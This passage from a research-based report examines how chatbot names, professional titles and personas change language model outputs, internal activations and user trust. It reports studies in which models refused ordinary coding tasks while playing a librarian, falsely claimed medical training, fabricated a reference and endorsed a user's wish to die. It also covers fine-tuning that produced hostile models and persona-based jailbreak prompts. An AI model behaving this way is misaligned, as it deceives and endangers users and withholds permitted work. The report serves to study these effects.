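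A week later, the model's name itself affected its answers. xAI had just launched Grok 4, and some users asked for its surname. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. The model picked up this association while answering, not during training. Similarly, when users asked what it thought about an issue, Grok 4 reasoned that it was Grok, made by xAI, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

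xAI responded by editing the prompt. It told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also noted that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so it evidently regarded the edit as incomplete.

A new name might have helped with the surname problem for a while, because a search for it would not have turned up the previous week's scandal, at least until journalists connected the two. But if xAI had changed only the label on the screen and not the name given to the model, Grok 4 would have gone on searching for "Grok". The opinion problem would probably have remained even with a new name in the prompt, because the model could still have identified xAI as its maker.

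### Joe or Maria?

Most companies that name a chatbot choose between names like Joe and Maria, which suggest a gender and perhaps an ethnic background. There is much less evidence on whether these names change the model's output than there is for names like ChatGPT and Gemini.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) varies the user's name, but most of its method could also be used to test the chatbot's own name. The study takes first names from North Carolina voter registrations. For most groups, it keeps a name only if at least 90% of the registered voters who have it share the same gender and ethnicity. It then puts each name into a sentence such as "My name is..." in the user's message or "The user's name is..." in the system prompt. A test of the chatbot's name would change only that sentence, to "Your name is...". Recent research does not seem to include such a test. In an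 avatar experiment, GPT-4o bargained harder when its picture wore black, which suggests that small cues about the model itself can affect its behavior, but this result is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a name such as "Maria".

Experiments that change only a model's name have measured a narrow range of behavior. They show that a name can change what a model calls itself, which names and companies it favors, and how it rates a product connected with its assigned identity. In the Grok case, the name also affected what the model looked up about itself. None of the name-swap experiments measured whether a model's medical answers became more accurate, whether it refused more dangerous requests, or whether it stopped claiming a license, which are the things the maker of "Dr. Ana" would most want to know. The self-preference figures come mainly from two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini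 2.0 Flash. A newer model that reliably gives its own name without a system prompt may be less likely to adopt a different identity.

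## Does a title or role make a model more accurate or safer?

A title such as "physician" implies knowledge, a way of talking to patients and duties that a name alone does not. People often assign a title in a prompt, hoping the model will do better work. In experiments, a title usually changes how answers sound. It makes them more accurate for some tasks and models, but in many tests it does not.

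### The early case for expert roles

By June 2023, a popular guide on Reddit was advising ChatGPT users to write "Act as a" followed by a role. Some researchers also reported benefits, including Kong and colleagues, who found that role-play prompts improved models' reasoning. But much of the early evidence was weak. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and some never ran the same tasks without a persona.

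*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) recounts that Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on factual questions in 2024 and found no reliable benefit. In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues reported that some personas made ChatGPT's output much more toxic, and Gupta and colleagues found that personas brought out biases in models' reasoning. Those two studies mostly used personas of public figures and demographic groups, so they are only indirect evidence about a job title like "Dr."

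### What a persona ought to change

Luz de Araujo and colleagues began with a question that earlier work had mostly skipped, which is what effect a persona should have. They proposed three requirements, or desiderata. Let M(p, T) be a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and let ∅ stand for no persona. The advantage of a persona is then

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T).

The first requirement is expertise advantage. An expert in the subject of the task should do at least as well as the model does with no persona, so Adv should not be negative. The second is robustness, which means that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, should make no difference. The researchers measured it by the worst result among the irrelevant personas:

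Rob(T) = min Adv(p, T), taken over the irrelevant personas p.

A robust model would score zero. The third requirement, fidelity, is that personas should perform in the order their relevant details suggest. For example, a persona with a graduate education should outperform one with only primary schooling. The measure is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the expected order to −1 for the reverse.

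The researchers then tested nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 27 tasks in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Expert personas mostly met the first requirement. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, they helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. This requirement is easy to meet, because "no significant difference" counts as a success. When Gemma-2-27B played a narrow specialist, it did significantly worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many.

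Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. The researchers tested 12 names, in lines such as "Your name is Gustavo", and six favorite colors. So even an ordinary name, with no job attached, can affect accuracy. But the study compared each name with no name at all, so it doesn't show how changing "Ana" to "Maria" would affect accuracy.

The robustness measure also makes names look somewhat more harmful than they are, because the lowest of 12 scores would tend to fall below the baseline by chance even if names had no effect. But chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 30 points, and in a regression across all the models and tasks, names and colors significantly lowered accuracy on average. Some of the loss may come from formatting, because the program that extracted answers looked for set patterns and could have missed a correct answer in an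 unusual layout.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes improved robustness only in the two largest, which had 70 billion parameters or more. Smaller models generally did worse with the instruction.

### A better score and more wrong answers

Hu and colleagues looked for a pattern in these mixed results by writing 12 personas and testing them on six fairly small models. Eight personas were experts in areas such as writing, mathematics and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths, from one short sentence to a paragraph of about 100 words.

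Two of the tests, MT-Bench and MMLU, measure different things. MT-Bench has 80 two-part requests in eight categories, and another model grades each reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, depth, clarity and accuracy. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, each with one correct answer.

The long expert personas raised MT-Bench scores in five of the eight categories (writing, roleplay, reasoning, information extraction and STEM) and lowered them in the other three (coding, mathematics and the humanities). On MMLU, every version of the expert personas reduced accuracy, from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

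Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, did better on one test and worse on another when given the role of a STEM expert than it did with no persona. Its score on the STEM part of MT-Bench rose from 8.28 to 8.75 out of 10. But its accuracy on the STEM questions in MMLU fell from 58.9% to 45.1%, so it made about a third more errors.

The two results are compatible because a grader can reward a reply for its structure and tone, while scoring against an answer key measures only whether the answer is correct. Hu and colleagues argue that the STEM persona adds no knowledge and only steers the model toward a format that the grader prefers. They also suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but they did not test this directly. If the maker of "Dr. Ana" judged the title by reading a few answers, it could easily mistake a more professional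 style for better medical advice.

The size of this loss may partly reflect how the test was scored. On the social science questions, where a "helpful assistant" persona stood in for an expert, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8% with the persona, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only lost access to some facts should not do worse than guessing, so the prompt probably disturbed how it chose a letter. Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D, so part of the loss might disappear if the model wrote out its answers.

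The paper concludes that expert personas consistently help with tasks that depend on style and format, but they lowered Mistral-7B's MT-Bench scores in all eight categories and its average from 8.74 to 7.16. The STEM score in the worked example is based on only ten MT-Bench questions.

### Do roles make models refuse more?

Hu and colleagues also measured how often models refused harmful requests. The clearest gain came from the safety monitor persona on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into producing harmful content. Refusals rose from 42 of the 79 prompts (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%).

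The long version of the persona told the model to evaluate each request for risk and keep firm boundaries, so it was a set of safety instructions written as a job description. The short version, "You are a safety monitor", produced about half the gain. So a role can make a model refuse more, at least when the role is about refusing. The role of "physician" might instead encourage a model to answer medical questions that it would otherwise refer to a doctor. The test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the safety monitor would also refuse harmless ones.

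Two of the six models refused almost no requests under any persona. Their developers had trained them to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and Hu and colleagues believe this erased the models' earlier safety training. They conclude that a persona can only strengthen behavior the model still has.

The paper's remedy, called PRISM, retrains the model to use persona-style answers selectively. The model answers practice questions with and without a persona, judges which answer is better, and learns to imitate the persona's answers where those were judged better. A small added component, the gate, then decides for each new question whether to use the learned style. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate used it for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of the prompts in the safety tests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and refusals on JailbreakBench rose from 55.7% to 62.0%. The method avoids most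 of the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but it requires retraining.

### Deeper but less clear

If the right role depends on the question, software could choose a role for each question. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested this idea with 1,140 invented questions and descriptions of 38 expert roles, from cardiologist to corporate lawyer. One version picked the description closest in meaning to the question. A hybrid version made a shortlist the same way, and a second model chose from it. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, wrote all the answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

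| Prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| Plain expert title | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Closest role description | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 |
| Hybrid choice | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

A plain title, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", made the answers seem more expert but less clear. It did not change accuracy and slightly lowered the safety score. Only the fuller role descriptions raised safety, perhaps because they included more about how a careful professional communicates. The hybrid method averaged 4.38 over six measures, and using no role averaged 4.39.

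The best method varied by subject and type of question. The hybrid method did best in medicine and psychology, and on questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain. The model did best with no role on questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. However, another model scored these answers, and a model used as a judge may give high scores to jargon that adds no depth.

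### Newer models follow instructions less strictly in a role

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took real conversations in which a user had given the model a role, and wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role. They also added rules that a program could check, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences".

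All eight models broke the rules more often when they were given a role. The share of answers that followed every rule fell by 17 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 in GPT-5.4, 29 in Gemini 3 Flash and 30 in Llama-3.3-70B. Longer answers did not explain the decline. A program checked the answers, so the result does not depend on a judge's opinion.

The benefits varied more. Scores for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen3.5 models and by about 8 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether the roles made answers more correct depended on which model judged them, so Ji and colleagues don't treat that result as general. Answers in a role also tended to include more unsupported details, such as statistics and the names of institutions, mainly because the answers were more elaborate. In one example, a model in the role of a cardiologist wrote a more expert guideline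 for treating acute heart failure but included a fabricated reference.

If roles also weaken safety instructions such as "never recommend a dose", the title "Dr." could make Ana's other safeguards less dependable. This is a guess, because the experiment tested rules about format and wording, and the role was in the user's message instead of the system prompt.

### "You are a physician"

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested medical titles on five medical language models. They ran each model with no persona and with a one-sentence system prompt assigning it the role of emergency physician, emergency nurse or helpful assistant. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. One set of cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or ministroke, and another had 201 less urgent cases.

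The medical titles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the emergency cases, but often lowered it by about 10 points in the less urgent ones. Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that a title shifts the model's behavior in a direction that suits some patients and not others, rather than simply adding expertise.

The titles may have worked mainly by making the models choose emergency care more often. Medical roles increased the share of patients the models labeled urgent, by as much as 21 percentage points in one model. If a title moves 20 patients from routine to emergency care and 18 of them need it, the model gains 18 correct answers and loses 2. If only 2 of them need it, the numbers reverse. The same title would therefore raise accuracy in a stroke unit, where many patients need emergency care, and lower it in a family practice, where few do, without changing the model's medical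 knowledge.

Describing the emergency physician as "bold" or "cautious" did not reliably control this tendency. In one model, the cautious physician chose emergency care slightly more often, and in another the bold one did.

The researchers also used 466 questions designed to draw out unsafe medical answers, and the medical titles looked better on these. Three clinicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which persona had produced each one. When they were at least 50% confident in their judgment, they preferred the medical persona's answer on safety 77.5% of the time. The comparison was small and included only cases in which three AI judges had already agreed on a winner. It also did not measure what patients would do with the answers.

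### The librarian who refused to code

A role can also leave out the task the model is given. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave 12 programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with either a neutral system prompt or one of three biographies, each several paragraphs long. Two biographies described software engineers, and the third described Linnea, a research librarian, without mentioning programming. The researchers ran every combination five times and tested the code automatically.

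Giving Opus an engineer persona did not improve its code. It passed 92% of the tests with no persona, 87% as a thorough engineer and 90% as a minimalist one, although it wrote 30% less text as the minimalist. The starting score of 92% left little room for improvement.

As Linnea, Opus passed 67%. In 55 of its 60 answers, usually at the start, it said it was a librarian and not a programmer. Twelve answers contained no code and scored zero. In one of these, it replied, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." The other 48 must have averaged about 84%, so refusals account for roughly three-quarters of the fall, and worse code for the rest.

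GPT-5.5 received the same biography but never claimed to be a librarian or declined a coding task. Its score fell from 97% to 95%.

Salomon and colleagues decided to count disclaimers and refusals only after noticing them, and they tested just one librarian on two models. The difference in test scores between the models was also no longer statistically significant once they accounted for similarity between answers to the same task. But a difference of 55 disclaimers to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

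The study suggests that giving a chatbot a humbler job is not a reliable way to make it safer. If Ana became a clinic receptionist, one model might decline to recommend a dose and another might recommend it anyway. The refusals also came with a new falsehood, since Opus is neither a doctor nor a librarian. The maker could instead tell the model directly not to recommend doses, and test whether it obeys.

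### What removing a title is likely to fix

The best evidence on role claims comes from *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025). Diep asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their expertise, beginning with how they had acquired their knowledge. The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of their answers when they had no persona or were presented as an AI assistant, but in only 36.2% when they had a professional persona. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. Some models claimed to have completed medical school and a surgical residency.

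Diep then tried to make the model more honest while keeping the neurosurgeon persona. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate of honest answers from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%, perhaps because the model took this as a request to stay in character. The effect of the first instruction varied widely between models. The rate rose by 89.5 percentage points in one and fell by 8 in another.

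If the maker of "Dr. Ana" deletes the title and biography and calls Ana an AI assistant, Ana should falsely claim to be a doctor much less often. This prediction goes slightly beyond Diep's data, which cover whether a model admitted to being AI but not whether it claimed a license or wrote a prescription.

Removing a title is less likely to eliminate factual errors than role claims, because errors such as the chatbot priest's approval of baptism with Gatorade probably come mostly from the model's training. Some errors may become rarer, since roles lowered accuracy in several experiments, but others may become more common. These are inferences from separate studies, none of which removed a title and then counted both role claims and factual errors in the same conversations.

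The results for stroke patients show that removing a title can also do harm. If the title "emergency physician" made a model send more people to the hospital, the same model called just "Ana" may send fewer and miss some who need to go. The maker could replace the title with an explicit instruction, such as to send anyone with sudden weakness on one side of the body to emergency care. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test whether such an instruction would preserve the gain, so the maker would have to check this on urgent and routine cases before removing the title.

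## How can a few words of identity change a model's output?

Adding the word "physician" to a prompt made medical models choose emergency care more often, even though the word contains no information about when to send a patient to the hospital. This happens because of how language models predict text.

### From the next word to the speaker

A model predicts the next word better if it takes account of who is speaking. After "The cardiologist looked at the scan and said", words about valves and arteries become more likely. Likewise, a model can continue a speech by Barack Obama in roughly his style.

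To predict a story's text well, a model must also account for what the characters want. Marks and colleagues quote a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before post-training). In it, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. David's ambition makes that reference likely, which Linda's request alone would not.

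A system prompt draws on the same ability. If it begins "You are Dr. Ana, an experienced family physician", the likeliest continuation is whatever such a physician would say. In simplified form, let c stand for a character who might be speaking. The probability of a reply y is then a weighted average over the possible characters:

P(y | s, x) = Σ P(y | c, x) · P(c | s, x), summed over c

As before, s is the system prompt and x is the user's messages. A new name or title in the prompt changes the last factor, the weight on each character.

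### The persona selection model

Companies don't want a product that might speak as anyone, so they use post-training to narrow the range of characters. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model can already play, the Assistant. Under this model, each training dialogue is evidence about that character. A patient, accurate answer makes patient and accurate characters more likely and rude ones less likely. They stress that post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the text of each conversation narrows further.

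This implies that a relabel matters to the extent that the new words are evidence about the character. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the words given one character ÷ probability given the other)

Suppose post-training leaves a model with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the speaker is an AI assistant rather than a human physician. The name "Ana" is about equally likely for either, so it hardly changes the odds. But if the words "an experienced family physician" are 5,000 times more likely to introduce a physician than an AI assistant, the odds become 5 to 1 in the physician's favor. These figures are invented, and a real model can blend the two characters, but on this theory, deleting Ana's job description should matter far more than changing her name.

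The best evidence for the theory comes from fine-tuning, further training on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a desire to harm people. In another experiment, they trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, stating that the United States had 38 states. Both results make sense if the training gave more weight to the kind of person who would plant a security hole or use an old bird name, whereas a learned habit about code or birds would not explain them. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broad hostility did not appear, presumably because doing what a user asks is poor evidence of malice.

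The theory may fit such results too easily. In a comment on Marks and colleagues' post, one reader argued that it could have explained the opposite outcome just as well, because most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so a model trained on it should have stayed friendly. A co-author replied that the training examples added vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which careless people don't do. The reader disputed this but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The reader's call for predictions made in advance still seems fair.

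### What lies behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains, and the answer affects how much a relabel can change. On the "operating system" view, the model is a simulator with no aims of its own, so all goal-directed behavior belongs to the character, and a different character could have quite different goals. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the model has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask, so a new name would change only the mask. The "router" view falls in between. It holds that post-training gives the model a simple mechanism for choosing a character, such as picking whichever one keeps the user engaged, and renaming a character would leave that mechanism in place.

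One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect text outside its own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user is about to flip a coin, with heads leading to a probability exercise, which the model likes, and tails to a harmful task it strongly avoids. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. On either view, some of the default Assistant's traits should carry over to a character called Ana.

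The theory may also become less accurate as training changes. Another commenter expected heavy training on long tasks to distort the Assistant until it was quite unlike the character it started as. Marks and colleagues think the theory could become less accurate, but they had not found it a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

### Following one word through the network

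Researchers can also look for an identity inside the network. A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, producing intermediate values called activations. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's numbers separately.

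Activation patching shows which component of a model carries a piece of information. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail and saves the activations from the first run, then repeats the second run with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the output moves toward the first run's output, that component carries information about the detail.

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) used this method on identities that differed by a single token, such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student". Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small and has 16 layers. It answered the MMLU questions under each of 16 identities. For ten pairs of identities, they took the questions the model got right under one identity and wrong under the other. They then patched one component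 at a time and measured how much the correct option's score rose relative to the average score of all four options.

The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. Patching the first MLP layer at the identity token alone worked almost as well as patching it at every token. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the answer, so they must have influenced it through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation of that kind of student, which the middle attention layers then use to shape the answer.

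On average, the probability of the correct answer differed by only 0.27 percentage points between negative and positive identities. Identities didn't often change the answer, and the patching results come only from questions where they did. All three models in the study had about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may distribute computation across their layers differently.

### The Assistant Axis

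Larger models seem to represent whole characters in an orderly way. An activation is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction may correspond to a trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a model's default character from all the others it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

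They began with 275 roles, including consultant, bard, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which made 1,200 answers per role. Another model filtered out answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also averaged the activations from answers that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

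v = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average activation across the roles)

Projecting a reply's activations onto v gives a single number, which is high when the model is acting as its usual self and low when it is playing a very different character.

Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were close to the Assistant, while bards and ghosts were far from it. Much of this arrangement seems to predate post-training. When the researchers shifted base models' activations toward the Assistant's end of the range, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. This supports the claim that post-training built the Assistant out of characters the model had already learned.

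A professional title may therefore move a model only a short way from its default. Lu and colleagues picked 50 roles near the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and found that the models usually took on the work but still described themselves as language models. Qwen, as a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, only when the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant. Diep's neurosurgeon persona rarely admitted to being an AI even without this push, perhaps because its prompt gave it 25 years of experience.

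### Drift in long conversations

A model can also move along the axis during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns and gave the tested models no system prompt. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but all three moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama failed to recognize that a simulated user was in a mental health emergency and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

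The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Drift thus seems to depend mostly on the user's current request, although earlier turns influence that request. Practical questions and well-defined tasks keep the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience move it away. If a priest's collar on the screen prompts users to confess, it could also move the model away from the Assistant, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

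The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often, so a reply far from the Assistant isn't necessarily harmful. Replies near the Assistant's end of the axis were very rarely harmful. In Qwen and Llama, the researchers stopped activations from falling below the Assistant's typical position on the axis, which cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability. An operator who can edit only the prompt can't do this, because it requires access to the network's internals.

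Long coding sessions can change how a model talks about itself, even though coding kept Lu's models near the Assistant. Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding itself, whereas *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied a real coding session at several points and asked each copy unrelated questions, many of them personal. Of 23 models, 17 sounded noticeably less like their usual selves than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. For example, a model that normally said it had no preferences might name Python as its favorite programming language, which is far less serious than giving harmful advice. The change often appeared early and did not build steadily. One short exchange reminding the model how to answer largely restored its usual tone.

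A persona assigned in a system prompt can drift too, often back toward the default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which Llama 2 70B talked to itself and drifted significantly within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues proposed that the original instruction loses influence because the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text the model attends to as the conversation grows.

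### What a persona keeps from the Assistant

A position on one axis doesn't show which of the Assistant's traits remain in a persona. A sparse autoencoder can give more detail. This separate network learns to rebuild each activation as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The patterns are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as teaching or offering help. Researchers can check when a feature is active, then strengthen or suppress it and see how the text changes.

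In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used this tool on Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The model replied to emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. In a separate condition, it wrote stories.

All four characters kept much of the Assistant, so in this model "You are Poppy" mostly added a dog's traits to the Assistant's own. A feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies from every speaker, including the dog. A feature for being an artificial system was active in between 47% and 98.9% of replies, depending on the character. In the stories, by contrast, almost all of the Assistant's trait and identity features, though not the one for being artificial, were active in at most 2.2% of samples.

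The differences between speakers grew from layer to layer. The Assistant and the four characters shared 24 of the selected features at layer 9, but only 9 at layer 22. Features for tone and subject matter, such as "childlike" or "teacher", mostly appeared in the middle and later layers. Jane was closest to the Assistant in style, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that helpful professionals are near the default.

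Danilov and colleagues also identified a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character instead of as an assistant playing one. One of the state's features was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's replies, 45% of Jane's and at least 97.5% of those from the other three characters. With no role assigned, the feature still sometimes became active, most often when the user expressed stress (23% of replies) or anger (16%). Gemma entered the state at once, while a Llama model entered it gradually over several turns. These results come from two small models and the few hundred features left after heavy filtering, so the method may have missed other parts of the Assistant.

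Personas also seem to share some of the internal signals a model uses for preference, even when the preferences themselves reverse. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple formula, called a probe, that used Gemma 3 27B's activations to predict which tasks it preferred as the Assistant. They then applied the probe to an evil persona, whose preferences ran slightly opposite to the Assistant's (r = −0.15). The probe's predictions still correlated positively with the evil persona's preferences (r = 0.24), whereas a probe that had learned only the Assistant's tastes should have gotten them backwards. The researchers found no clear sign of one fixed set of preferences beneath all the personas, which counts somewhat against the shoggoth view.

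### Traits learned from similar characters

A new persona can also bring out habits that the default rarely shows. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people, half about helpful characters and half about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters might start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. When the fine-tuned Assistant was told not to do something in ordinary conversations, it showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, so the gap wasn't due to bees being easier to learn.

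When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the result reversed, and the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one. The model's parameters already held both habits, and the persona determined which one appeared. The effect was generally stronger when the persona more closely resembled the character. In another experiment, one type of character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As the researchers added these traits to the system prompt, that character's habit tended to become more common.

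The resemblance can involve details that no developer chose. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on stories that differed only in the university named on the helper's mug or sweatshirt. The Assistant picked up the habit of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious ones. Harmful habits also transferred. After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper giving subtly bad advice after an insult, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. If the maker of "Dr. Ana" tests the chatbot under one persona, it could miss a habit that appears only under another.

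These results complicate the persona selection model. The stories were about other people, so they gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, and no familiar type of person talks about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* proposes that the model carries a behavior from one situation to another when its internal representations of the two are similar. On this account, a persona prompt works by making the conversation more like some training texts than others, and the reply doesn't have to come from one coherent character.

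### Why the default often survives a new name

Even a detailed character description can leave most of a model's advice unchanged. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) built 17 characters on one model and asked them the same questions. All 17 answered the factual questions correctly, in very different voices. A skeptical character and an earnest one gave nearly the same core advice about a friend's weak novel and about a coworker who took credit for the user's work, though the skeptic added precautions, such as gathering evidence before going to a manager. This was a small set of case studies. Easy questions, such as one about the Great Wall of China, also wouldn't reveal the accuracy losses that roles caused in harder tests.

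This stability probably has several causes. Post-training supplies too much evidence about the Assistant for a name to outweigh, and personas reuse many of the Assistant's features. The system prompt also becomes a smaller part of the context as the conversation grows, while the parameters affect every token equally. Ordinary requests can also return a model to the Assistant persona. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen began as a criminal character, but a series of practical questions returned its activations to the Assistant's range. It then refused a harmful request in half of the runs, after complying consistently earlier in the conversation.

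A new name can still outweigh the default when the task depends on the name itself, as it did in the word-association experiments.

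## Do people trust an AI more when it has a human name or face?

Changing the name or portrait on the screen doesn't change the model's output, but it may change how people judge it. Recent experiments show that human-like design can make an AI seem somewhat more human, but two of the largest found no overall increase in trust. Companies give chatbots human names and faces partly to win users' trust, and critics object because they fear users will trust the chatbots too much, so both assume that these features increase trust.

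### Politeness to a computer

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues tested whether people treat computers socially, following the same rules of conduct they use with other people. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes their best-known experiment, on whether people are polite to computers. People usually answer more kindly when an interviewer asks about his own performance than when someone else asks about it.

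In the experiment, a computer presented 20 facts about American culture to Stanford students, gave them a test, and praised its own teaching. Half of the students then rated the computer on the same machine, and half on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if the students were being polite to the computer they were rating. Yet it had no name, picture or voice, and it called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

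Nass and Reeves concluded that people apply social rules to machines automatically, a theory now called Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. They argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so a machine that gives social cues sets off the same reactions. The theory doesn't require people to believe the machine is a person. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* lists related experiments in which people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own color team. A human name or face is another social cue, so on this theory it should make people respond to a machine more as they would to a person.

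Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants and did not find the politeness effect. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar thinks the original effect depended on novelty, because in the early 1990s even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email and had never used a machine that behaved socially. The participants in the repeat may also have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite on both. The first result may also have been partly luck, since it came from only ten people in each group.

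*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the failed replication doesn't settle how people treat chatbots, because chatbots give much stronger social cues than a plain desktop computer and are still new enough for the theory to apply. A revised version of the theory, summarized in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, holds that people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. If the theory applies only to new technology, or if people do learn separate habits, a human name may matter less as they get used to chatbots, and older experiments may overstate its effect today.

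### A car called Iris

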